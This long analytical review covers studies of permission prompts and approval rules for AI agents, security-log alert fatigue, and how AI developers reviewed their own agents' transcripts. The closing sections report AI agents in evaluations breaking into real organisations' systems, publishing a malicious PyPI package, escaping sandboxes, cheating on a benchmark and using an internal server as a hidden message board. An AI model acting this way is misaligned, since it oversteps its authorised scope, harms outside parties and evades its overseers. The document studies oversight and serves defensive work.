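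The experiments also used different definitions of a mistake. Yan counted an action as unwanted if the assigned task didn't call for it, even if the user might welcome it. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action individually, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, this group blocked 68% of the unwanted actions, so it may have been better at spotting real harm than the overall figure suggests.

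Besides keeping users alert, fake dangerous commands could help distinguish between these explanations. With developers' consent, a toolmaker could occasionally show the commands while the developers worked on their own projects, and vary their frequency and wording. As in Anthropic's experiment, nothing dangerous would run, but the developers would have their own files to protect.

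## Can better prompts or standing rules help?

Redesigning permission prompts can reduce their number. In one small experiment, people who saw more detailed prompts approved less than half as many unsafe requests. But letting users write their own rules made them block fewer unwanted actions, and no study has tested a redesigned prompt for longer than about an hour.

### Rules set in advance

With a standing rule, the user decides on a whole class of actions before the agent starts work, instead of judging each one in the middle of a task. In Yan's August 2026 experiment, one group of 35 people wrote such rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They then supervised the same simulated day as the other two groups.

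| How the group decided | People | Prompts per person | Unwanted actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review, then approval | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Own rules, then approval | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The rules cut prompts by about 40%, but the people who wrote them had a block rate 20 percentage points lower than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The difference between the rules group and the automated review group was not statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rules also saved little time because they took time to write, though a user would only have to write them once.

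Most of the rules postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under the "ask" rules, users were asked about 199 unwanted actions and approved 133 (67%). Only 15 unwanted actions ran automatically under "allow" rules. An "ask" rule is only as safe as the user's later answer, even though it can look like a cautious compromise.

Participants had a decent reason to avoid "never". Three of the four categories mixed unwanted actions with necessary ones, such as deleting an old timesheet and deleting a duplicate itinerary, and "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required. That reason doesn't apply to private information, which the task never required the assistant to read, yet 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" for it. If all 35 had chosen "never" for private information, the group would have blocked about 54%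 of unwanted actions overall, still slightly less than people who reviewed each action individually.

The rules group also approved each of the seven unwanted actions more often when asked. For example, 17 of the 23 people who were asked let the assistant read their private messages, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that was asked about every action. Part of this difference arises because the most cautious people in the rules group had chosen "never" and so didn't see the prompt. But the assistant read the messages of 19 of the 35 people in the rules group (54%), compared with 35% in the other group, so this can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment didn't test this, though participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

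More than half of the rules group joined in a second round of recruitment that filled only that group, which weakens the random assignment. The result was similar without those participants. A bigger limitation is that the session took about 11 minutes and nobody's money or messages were at stake. Yan also matched actions to rules by hand. In a separate test, software that used a model for the matching failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

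Developers' own rules often allow too much, such as Claude Code rules that permit any Python command. Anthropic now suspends such broad rules while auto mode is on. A rule that forbids an action is more useful because it blocks the action without anyone having to check afterwards, provided the software recognises the action.

### Showing consequences instead of commands

A prompt can also mislead a careful user by leaving out what makes an action dangerous. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A malicious note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks the user for permission to send the auditor that file. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so the user can discover the problem only by connecting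 the request to an earlier step.

In their November 2026 experiment, 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface. The first showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but placed a sentence about the combined effect above the buttons and highlighted the steps that supported it.

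| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but this is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence display than with the plain log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The consequence display made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that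 one sentence may compress such a chain too much.

The fuller displays also made people refuse more legitimate requests, which would matter more in ordinary use than in the experiment, where half of all requests were unsafe. If only one request in 100 were unsafe and approval rates for each kind stayed the same, then out of 10,000 requests, users of the consequence display would stop about 31 more unsafe ones than users of the short description, but would also refuse about 580 more legitimate ones. But approval rates would probably change if unsafe requests were that rare.

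A consequence display also depends on software that works out the consequence correctly. A user might trust a confident but incomplete summary more than a bare command. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked six as having too little evidence to classify. The team also had the monitor block actions automatically, including those it couldn't classify. For two small models under attack, this cut runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7, out of 120 each. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. If a monitor is this accurate, a toolmaker could let it block clear violations and ask people only about the uncertain cases.

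#### What will this command do?

Shell commands are harder to summarise. For example, "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a project can define it to delete the source code. A prompt that showed the typical description would not warn the user that source code would be deleted.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a system called Caper that finds out by running the command:

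1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's sandbox and runs the command there without internet access.
2. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted.
3. A model compares this report with the user's task.
4. Caper keeps the result if the model approves, or restores the saved copy if it doesn't.

The test used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a harmful tool, and 102 "twins" in which the same command ran a harmless one. Caper blocked the command in 84.3% of the harmful tasks and 1.0% of the twins. The same model blocked 61.8% of the twins without the report, and also 61.8% when it had to predict the effects instead of observing them. Observing the effects therefore helped the model distinguish harmful tasks from their twins, while predicting them mainly led it to block both.

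In another set of tasks, Caper's reports were typically under a kilobyte, short enough for a person to read. But no people reviewed them, so it is unclear whether a human approver would benefit as much as the model did. In a separate survey of 203 developers, Wu and colleagues list this as an open question, including whether a preview would improve people's decisions or only make them more confident. A malicious program could also evade Caper by detecting the sandbox and behaving well until later.

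### Reusing an approval within strict limits

A user who clicks "always allow" for a file-search tool while working in a sales folder may also have approved it for the folder that holds their passwords. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system called Conleash that limits each approval to similar actions. It sits between the agent and its MCP tools and describes every tool call by four properties:

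φ = (where the data come from, where they go, how sensitive they are, what the call does)

Once the user has approved a boundary φ′, Conleash runs a new call without asking if the call is no broader than φ′ on any of the four properties (φ ⊑ φ′). An approval can also name a particular folder or recipient. If the user has approved searches in the sales folder, another search there runs at once, but a search of the whole home directory triggers a new prompt with several narrower and wider options. Users can also set limits in plain language that no later approval overrides.

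In a study published in May 2026, 16 people tried Conleash and an ordinary prompt on three tasks each. They chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. Conleash let 41.9% of tool calls through under earlier approvals, and 15 of the 16 people preferred it.

Li and colleagues regard the larger number of lasting approvals as good for security because each had limits. Limited approvals are clearly safer than unlimited ones, but participants with the ordinary prompt mostly avoided unlimited approvals in the experiment, and a one-time approval grants less than a lasting one. Li and colleagues argue that people who click "Allow once" aren't necessarily safer, since only 3 of the 16 said they normally read prompts carefully. That is a fair point about the ordinary prompt, but it also applies to Conleash, because the same people have to read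 its prompts.

Li and colleagues don't report the most important number, which is how often participants refused actions beyond what the user had asked for. Four of the six comparison tasks contained such actions, for example reading a secret key while fixing a bug. They report that Conleash recognised 278 of 291 boundary crossings (95.5%) in 50 recorded sessions from six developers. Not every crossing is dangerous. If users refused the dangerous ones as rarely as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands (13.6%), detection and refusal together would stop only about 13% of them. Users might do better with fewer and more informative prompts, but crossings made up a fifth of all tool calls in those sessions, so prompts might still be common.

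The absolute limits are more promising. Participants wrote 48 of them in three further tasks, and Conleash enforced all but three, which were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos". But the tasks told participants what needed protecting, such as a private tax document. Yan's participants, who had to write general rules without knowing what the assistant would do, seldom chose "never". People may find it easier to write a firm rule about a particular file than about a whole category. Toolmakers could test this by asking for limits at the start of each task.

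Conleash also assumes that the MCP servers aren't malicious. One of the study's authors watched every session by video call, which probably made some participants more careful.

### What practitioners want to know before approving

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. For file deletion, 69% were less willing to grant permission, and 23% said they would never allow it.

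Interviewees also considered whether they could reverse the damage. One who was wary of deletions kept backups and used version control, which stores earlier versions of code. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt show whether and how the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. When Wu and colleagues asked developers in their survey what would make them give agents more freedom, 34 of 175 (19%) mentioned ways to limit or undo mistakes.

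An undo button is a sensible idea because it still helps after a user has approved the wrong thing. It could also reduce the number of prompts, since a tool could run reversible actions immediately and ask only about the others. Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user could cancel a reversible action.

But undoing an agent's changes can't bring back information that has left the computer. The Caper team also tested a file system, designed by Zhong and colleagues, that shows an agent its changes and lets it undo them. When hidden tools deleted or overwrote files, harm occurred in 35.3% of tasks, compared with 71.6% without any approval system. In a broader set of tasks that included leaked passwords and other secrets, the file system brought no improvement (21.2% compared with 19.7%). The Caper team attributes this to the leaks, because nobody can recall a secret after an agent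 has sent it.

Salerno and colleagues also warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a user's settled preference. Thirty-four percent of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time, and some interviewees approved requests without much thought when a deadline was close. This is a problem for Yan's suggestion that software propose a narrower "allow" rule after several similar approvals. The user would have to confirm the rule, but a tired user may do so without much thought.

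Refusals can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. A prompt could offer separate answers for "don't run this command" and "don't try to do this at all".

### The missing trial

The three user experiments lasted between about 11 minutes and an hour, which is too short to tell whether a design worked because it was better or because it was new. Even the polymorphic warnings lost some of their effect within three weeks. Novelty may have especially favoured Conleash, because its participants compared it with the kind of prompt that most of them already dismissed with "always allow". Nobody has followed users of a redesigned permission prompt for nearly as long as the seven months that Yu and colleagues followed code reviewers.

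A useful trial would randomly assign developers the old prompt or a new one for several months while they work on their own projects. Each developer would see one fake dangerous command in the first week and another in the last month, among hundreds of real requests. The researchers would also measure how many legitimate requests developers refused and how long they spent on prompts. If the new prompt were better only in the first week, novelty would be the likely reason.

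Such a trial wouldn't have to be very large. If developers caught 14% of the dangerous commands with the old prompt, a trial with about 130 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 28% at the usual 5% significance level. A company with a popular coding agent could easily recruit that many. Even if the new prompt doubled the catch rate, developers would still approve almost three-quarters of the dangerous commands they saw.

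## Do organisations read their security logs, and what follows when they do?

Many organisations that suffer a break-in have a record of it in their logs but learn of it from somebody else. Software can flag suspicious entries, but it often raises far more alerts than a security team can examine. Acting quickly on an entry can have a large effect. In one hospital, emailing staff the same night they looked at patients' records without permission cut repeat offences by 95%.

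### Evidence that nobody looked at

Verizon's *2010 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 141 breaches that the company or the US Secret Service investigated. The victim's logs contained evidence of the breach in 86% of cases, but outsiders discovered 61% of the breaches. If both figures refer to the same cases, at least 47% of victims had evidence in their logs but learned of the breach from someone else. Reading logs can have uncovered at most the remaining 39%, and probably much less, because victims also discover breaches in other ways.

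In the accompanying press release, Verizon (2010) blamed a lack of staff, tools or processes. Bryan Sartin, who co-wrote the report, told Krebs on Security (2010), "The data was all there, they just weren't looking at it." He disagreed with companies' frequent complaint that finding an attack in a log was like finding a needle in a haystack. Anyone who scrolls quickly through a web server's log, he said, sees the same kind of request over and over, and then one that is 33 lines long instead of three. He thought companies made the problem worse by buying detection devices that produced even more logs.

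Sartin had the advantage of knowing there had been a breach. Someone doing a routine check doesn't know whether the log contains an attack, and on most days it won't contain a successful one. A commenter under the article who also scrolls through logs this way found it effective, but said members of the same team varied greatly in how well they spotted changes. The commenter preferred scripts that hide the normal entries and leave the rest for a person to review.

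A trace in a log means that someone reading the log could have discovered the breach, but not necessarily before the attacker had taken the data. Krebs on Security therefore went further than the evidence when it also wrote that the victims could have prevented 86% of the breaches by looking for unusual patterns in their logs.

### Where detection stands now

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes yearly figures from the intrusions it investigates. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers investigations in 2025 and gives three ways victims first learned of an intrusion.

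| How the victim found out | All intrusions | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| Found evidence internally | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organisation reported it | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker announced it | 14% | 44% |

The internal share rose from 43% in 2024. It includes every kind of internal discovery, so it doesn't show that half of the victims read their logs.

The median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, but the median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false pretences. Overall, the median was nine days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them. This difference may exaggerate the benefit of looking for intruders, because outsiders can only report intrusions that the victims haven't already found, and these tend to be older and better hidden.

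Detection has become much faster over the longer run. According to Fixed Intel, a security news website, Mandiant's median time to detection was 146 days in 2015. Better monitoring may explain much of the improvement, but ransomware probably contributed too. Ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to demand payment, so victims learn of the intrusion even if nobody reads the logs.

Such an announcement often comes too late to protect the data. Tarre (2026) reported a survey of more than 1,800 security and IT leaders in which 49% of ransomware victims had detected the attack only after their data was stolen (*Ransomware victims spot attacks only after data theft*). ExtraHop, which published the survey, sells network monitoring and so had a commercial interest in a high number.

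#### The successes that investigators don't see

Companies usually call an investigator when something has gone wrong. If a company's staff read an alert and block the intruder ten minutes later, they have little reason to hire Mandiant, and their success doesn't appear in Mandiant's figures.

This bias can make log reading look useless even where it works well. Suppose 1,000 intruders all leave traces in logs, and staff who read the logs stop 900 of them before any data is lost. The other 100 cause breaches. An investigator who examines those breaches will correctly report that every victim missed evidence in its logs, even though log reading stopped 90% of the intruders. Verizon's 86% covers only breaches, so it doesn't measure how often reading logs prevents them.

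Intrusions that nobody ever discovers are also missing, which biases the result in the other direction by making the typical time undetected look shorter than it is.

Changes in the mix of cases can look like trends. Mandiant's median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, but the company attributes this largely to more cases involving espionage and North Korean IT workers. Similarly, 39% of victims in Verizon's report found their own breach, compared with 52% in Mandiant's, but this difference doesn't show progress because the two companies investigated different kinds of cases.

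### Thirteen thousand alerts a day

Records from inside a single organisation avoid part of this bias, because they include attacks that staff dealt with themselves. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses such records from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois with more than 17,000 active users. Nine people work in its security operations centre, which watches for attacks and responds to them.

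The centre's network monitoring tool raised an average of 134,738 alerts a day from April 2018 to August 2020, and 24,965 a day from December 2020 to July 2022. By the later period, software handled 45% of the alerts automatically, mostly by blocking the sender, which left about 13,764 a day for people. If all nine worked an eight-hour shift every day and did nothing else, they would have 19 seconds for each alert. The true load was higher, because these counts exclude alerts from the centre's other tools, which Yang and colleagues could not access.

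The team sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the second period by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Harmless event that matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The log reader's job was harder than the 0.01% figure suggests. The 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, and one very noisy attacker caused 1,101 of them. The other two attacks produced 13 alerts between them, fewer than one in every million alerts.

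The centre itself caused some of the noise. About 2.7 million alerts came from security testers it had engaged to probe its network, and 2.6 million were mostly reports that the monitoring tool had failed to log something. Filters can remove much of this noise, but someone first has to work out which alerts are harmless. Yang and colleagues needed two of the centre's analysts and a lot of manual checking to do this, and they still couldn't explain almost a quarter of the alerts.

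The alerts were useful. Through the monitoring tool, the centre detected seven of the 11 known successful attacks it suffered during the years covered by the alert data. Account owners noticed two others, and other people or tools found the last two. Staff detected 66% of 227 successful attacks over 20 years on the day they began, although they could establish a start time for only about half of the attacks. This record is much better than Verizon's figures would suggest, and it comes from a centre with a dedicated team.

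The tool did worst when an intruder generated little activity. It mostly reacted to what attackers did after breaking in, such as scanning other computers. It gave no useful alert when somebody used a stolen account to take a few credentials or meeting notes. An agent that sends one password to the wrong address would probably be just as hard to spot.

### Why a good detector still raises mostly false alerts

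In an earlier example, about ten in eleven of a sensitive guardrail's flags were false because dangerous commands were so rare. The same arithmetic applies to log alerts. Let π be the share of events that are dangerous, t the share of dangerous events that the detector flags, and f its false positive rate, the share of harmless events that it flags. The share of alerts that are true is then

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

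Suppose a company's agents carry out a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous, and a detector flags 99% of the dangerous actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises about ten true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so about 1% of its alerts are true. If each alert takes five minutes to check, a day's alerts take about 84 hours, which is full-time work for ten or eleven people.

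Raising t from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of alerts that are true. For half of them to be true, f would have to fall to roughly π, which here means flagging one harmless action in 100,000, a hundred times fewer than this detector does. A vendor that advertises only its detection rate therefore leaves out the false-alarm rate, which determines how much work the customer will have.

The detector still greatly narrows the search, since one in every 100 alerts points to a dangerous action, compared with one in every 100,000 entries in the raw log. But one in 100 is too few to keep a reader interested, because people miss rare targets and ignore unreliable alarms.

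Grouping alerts can help more than reading them faster. During the noisy attack at the research centre, one computer caused 1,100 alerts in four hours, while the average computer caused 0.14 in that time. A list of computers ranked by number of alerts would have put it at or near the top. Yang and colleagues also found that successful attacks produced unusually rare combinations of alerts, but they had only three attacks to test this on.

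### How analysts regard false alarms

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21, from seven centres. The 99% figure is one lead analyst's estimate: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The analyst added that they had to look at the alarms anyway. One survey participant also reported one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, but another reported 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

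Analysts distinguished a false alarm, where the tool is wrong, from a "benign trigger", where the tool correctly detects something that the organisation has a good reason to allow. One interviewee had a customer who sells a product called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alarm. The team couldn't turn the rule off because it might catch a real attack.

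A more accurate detector would reduce false alarms, but it would still report benign triggers, such as an old version of Java that a company has decided to keep. Dealing with benign triggers takes knowledge of the organisation that often doesn't reach the people reading the alerts. One team investigated a large amount of strange network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them.

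The way organisations manage analysts can add to the problem. Some centres judge staff by how many alerts they close, which rewards quick dismissal. Analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they feel the opposite pressure and pass on almost anything suspicious for fear of missing something, so the customer receives the noise.

An organisation can read a warning and still not act on it, as happened at the American retailer Target in 2013. Criminals installed malware on its network to steal customers' card details. A detection tool that Target had bought for $1.6 million a few months earlier detected the malware and raised an alarm. Analysts in Bangalore saw the alarm and told the team in Minneapolis, which took no action.

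Target's tool could also have deleted the malware automatically, but the company's security staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because teams that have seen many false alarms don't trust software to act alone when a mistake could disrupt the business. Leaving an AI guardrail in detect mode is much the same choice. The choice is reasonable, but the tool then depends on staff taking its alarms seriously.

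### How fast a reader has to be

At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker got into a database server at the Illinois research centre through an account with no password. The first alert appeared two minutes later, as the attacker downloaded files to the server and began using it to scan other computers. An analyst recognised the attack at 7:11, about three and a half hours after it began, and cut the server off. By then the server had made thousands of attempts to guess passwords on outside machines.

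More of the centre's attacks began outside working hours than within them, but the team discovered attacks most often between 8 and 10 in the morning. It found the fewest on Sundays and the most on Mondays. The centre runs around the clock, but fewer people are there at night.

Some attackers now need much less than three and a half hours. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an intrusion at an Argentine healthcare organisation, traced by the security company CrowdStrike, in which the attacker used AI agents. When the network's defences blocked one attempt, an agent switched to another method 29 seconds later. Within a further 17 minutes, it had copied five scrambled passwords from the server that controls the network's accounts. An analyst who took as long as the one in Illinois would have been about three hours too late. Microsoft (2026)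 similarly wrote in its annual security report that AI has compressed the security cycle "from days to minutes".

Criminal groups also cooperate more closely. One group often breaks in and passes its access to another, which may then steal data or demand a ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Defenders usually have longer than 22 seconds to prevent damage, since the second group may wait before using its access. But they can no longer count on having a working day to deal with a minor infection before a more serious attacker gets in.

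For this reason, Kutscher, a vice president at Mandiant, advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as high priority. That is sensible for any single alert but hard to follow for a team that gets 13,764 a day, because the analyst still has to decide which to open first. Such a team can respond within minutes only if software takes the first step, for instance by disconnecting the affected computer until someone has checked it.

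### What happened when a hospital acted on its logs

The clearest evidence that logs can reduce harm comes from a trial in which staff caused the harm and it happened slowly. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports on a large academic medical centre whose monitoring software flagged employees who opened patients' records without permission. The hospital forbids staff to look up relatives, colleagues and friends without written authorisation.

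Between January and July 2018, the software flagged 444 employees for opening a patient's record without a known work-related purpose. The hospital emailed 219 of them on the night of the access, telling them what the system had identified and that it was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. Nobody faced discipline until the trial was over.

| | Emailed that night | Not emailed |
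|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |
| Violations per employee, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

When the hospital logged a violation but sent no email, 40% of the employees offended again. The log was equally complete and accurate for both groups, so the difference between them came from the email, or from employees knowing that somebody had noticed.

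The 95% reduction counts only repeat violations. Every employee in the trial had already committed at least one violation before any email was sent. If the first violations are included, the emails reduced the total per employee by 58%. Nearly all of the later violations (313 of 326) involved the same patient as the first, so they may have exposed less new information than violations involving other patients would have.

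There are reasons to be careful with the trial. Protenus (2022), announcing the result, noted that Culbertson is its chief executive and co-founder, and the company sells software that monitors access to patient records. The registry entry, MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, names Protenus as lead sponsor and describes a randomised trial. The article's text also says that the hospital chose the recipients at random, but its title calls the trial nonrandomised. The methods section describes a statistical test of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which seems to be left over from another paper. These are careless mistakes, but a difference between 4 people and 90 is far too large to be due to chance.

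The result may not transfer well to other settings, because the email met most of the conditions under which warnings work. It was about something the reader had just done, and it was correct, since the hospital later verified every violation. To obey it, the employee only had to leave their curiosity unsatisfied. The trial report doesn't give the number of innocent employees who would have received the email in everyday use, or show whether the effect lasted beyond seven months. An email like this can only influence a person who is able to stop, so it would do nothing about an outside attacker or a guardrail that lets through the same kind of mistake every day.

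### Four benefits, with different deadlines

Logs can help in four ways, and only one of them always requires somebody to read the log promptly.

| Benefit | What it requires | How soon somebody must read the log |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping harm in progress | An alert and the power to intervene | Before the harm is complete, sometimes within seconds |
| Deterrence | People who expect to be caught | Soon enough that misuse has consequences |
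| Recovery | A complete record that the attacker can't erase | After somebody discovers the harm, but before the log expires |
| Learning | Somebody who can change the system | Weeks or months later is often enough |

Organisations have to read their logs soonest when they want to stop harm in progress. The Illinois analyst acted after thousands of password guesses, but in time to prevent more.

Deterrence is less urgent. In the hospital's control group, 27% of the repeat violations came within ten days of the first. An email sent ten days after the first violation could still have prevented the other 73%, if it had worked as well as one sent the same night. The trial didn't test delayed emails, which might be less persuasive, but a weekly review would probably have prevented many repeat violations.

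Logs can deter people even if nobody reads every entry, as long as people believe somebody might. It is unclear how much that belief deters them, since the trial can't show how many employees never opened a forbidden record because they knew about the monitoring. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey at one medical centre in Taiwan, found that the certainty of punishment had less influence on staff's intention to follow the rules when they perceived more monitoring. The survey measured intentions, not behaviour, but it gives reason to doubt that more monitoring always increases compliance. Outside attackers may erase the log, as Mandiant has seen skilled intruders do.

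Logs can help a company recover from a break-in even if nobody reads them until long afterwards, provided they still exist. The company needs to know which accounts the attacker used and what data left. At the Illinois centre, finding this out took an average of 53 days for attacks after 2016. Many companies keep logs for 90 days, but intruders who used a stealthy program called BRICKSTORM went undetected for an average of 393. If a company with 90-day logs discovers a break-in after 393 days, the entries about how it began have been gone for about ten months. The company may then have to tell customers to assume their data was taken, because it can't prove otherwise. Mandiant recommends sending logs immediately to central storage, where an intruder on the original machine can't wipe them, and keeping them for longer.

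Learning from an attack is the least urgent response, but its effects can last the longest. In one attack that the Illinois monitoring tool missed, somebody used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency. The team studied the incident and wrote a rule to detect mining, which later caught an insider mining Bitcoin on the centre's machines. After the database break-in, the centre began to block one of the attacker's methods automatically, so stopping it no longer depends on an analyst being available.

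In that case the people who read the logs could also change the system. A company that makes a guardrail or agent framework usually doesn't see the logs, because they are on its customers' computers. A hundred customers could each record the same failure of a default setting, and the company could correct it for all of them, but it would learn of the failure only if one of them read the log and reported it.

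## Do AI developers read the logs of their own agents?

Anthropic and OpenAI kept detailed records of what their agents did in 2026, yet agents from both companies broke into other organisations' computers. Anthropic had read only some of its records. OpenAI's staff received several alarms, investigated them and let the agents' work continue. Both companies now use AI models to read far more of their records. The models make this practical, but their reading is not fully reliable.

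### Anthropic found the break-ins months later

The break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking ability by having a model break into a target computer and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told its model, Claude, that it had no internet access. But Anthropic's partner Irregular had built the test environment, and a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet without either company knowing. Each run produced a transcript, the full record of the model's messages, reasoning and tool calls.

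In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into systems unrelated to the exercise. From April, three other models broke into three organisations' systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

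On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It identified three incidents on 24 July, in a review of 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

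The January incident was discovered only in August, when Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It published the results on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The January incident therefore went undiscovered for at least six months, and the earliest of the others for about three months. Nobody had a reason to look until a competitor published bad news. Once Anthropic started looking, it found three incidents in a day, so neither recording the logs nor reading them quickly was the main obstacle.

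Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally used automated review on only a sample of transcripts afterwards (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If the sample had been 10% of transcripts, an invented figure, it would have had a 10% chance of including an incident that occurred in a single run, as three of the four did. The Opus 4.7 incident involved four runs, so the chance of including at least one of them would have been about 34%.

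Anthropic read the transcripts too late to prevent most of the harm. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package after about an hour, without help from Anthropic. Someone reading the transcripts during the runs could have acted much earlier, because the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and Mythos 5 first spent time trying to get a phone number and an email address to open a PyPI account.

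Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring would have exposed the problem sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic also believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

Isolation is the stronger remedy, but both companies mistakenly thought they already had it, and they could have discovered the mistake from a log. In an environment that should have no internet access, one successful connection to an outside address proves that something is wrong, so an alert for such connections would have almost no false positives. Checking for these connections is much easier than deciding whether a day-long transcript contains misconduct.

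### What the searches could miss

In its first search, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, because there were so many to search and the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agent missed a whole set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including the one from January, so better judgement in reading the selected transcripts would not have helped.

The second search had two stages:

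1. An initial scan checked 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It passed on 9.2 million, or about 2%.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

This search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the first, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

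Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is a weak test of the search. If the incidents are independent, a search with a 47% chance of catching each one would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew about the four when it ran the wider search, and all of them came from one partner's exercises. Planting unfamiliar fake incidents among the transcripts would be a better test.

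Anthropic also took much longer to understand the incidents than to find them. It found the first three in a day, but took almost seven weeks to publish a better explanation than its first. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. By September, after closer reading and further experiments, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour reckless. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims in July based solely on what Claude said it believed.

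### OpenAI investigated the alarms and carried on

OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They used Artifactory, an internal server meant to supply software packages, as a message board and a route to the internet.

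OpenAI had several chances to notice. The table uses the dates in the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Staff saw an agent using a message board, and saw forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run could continue |
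| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the Artifactory server | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, took the server offline and revoked their credentials |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the evaluation and, on 20 July, found the link to Hugging Face |

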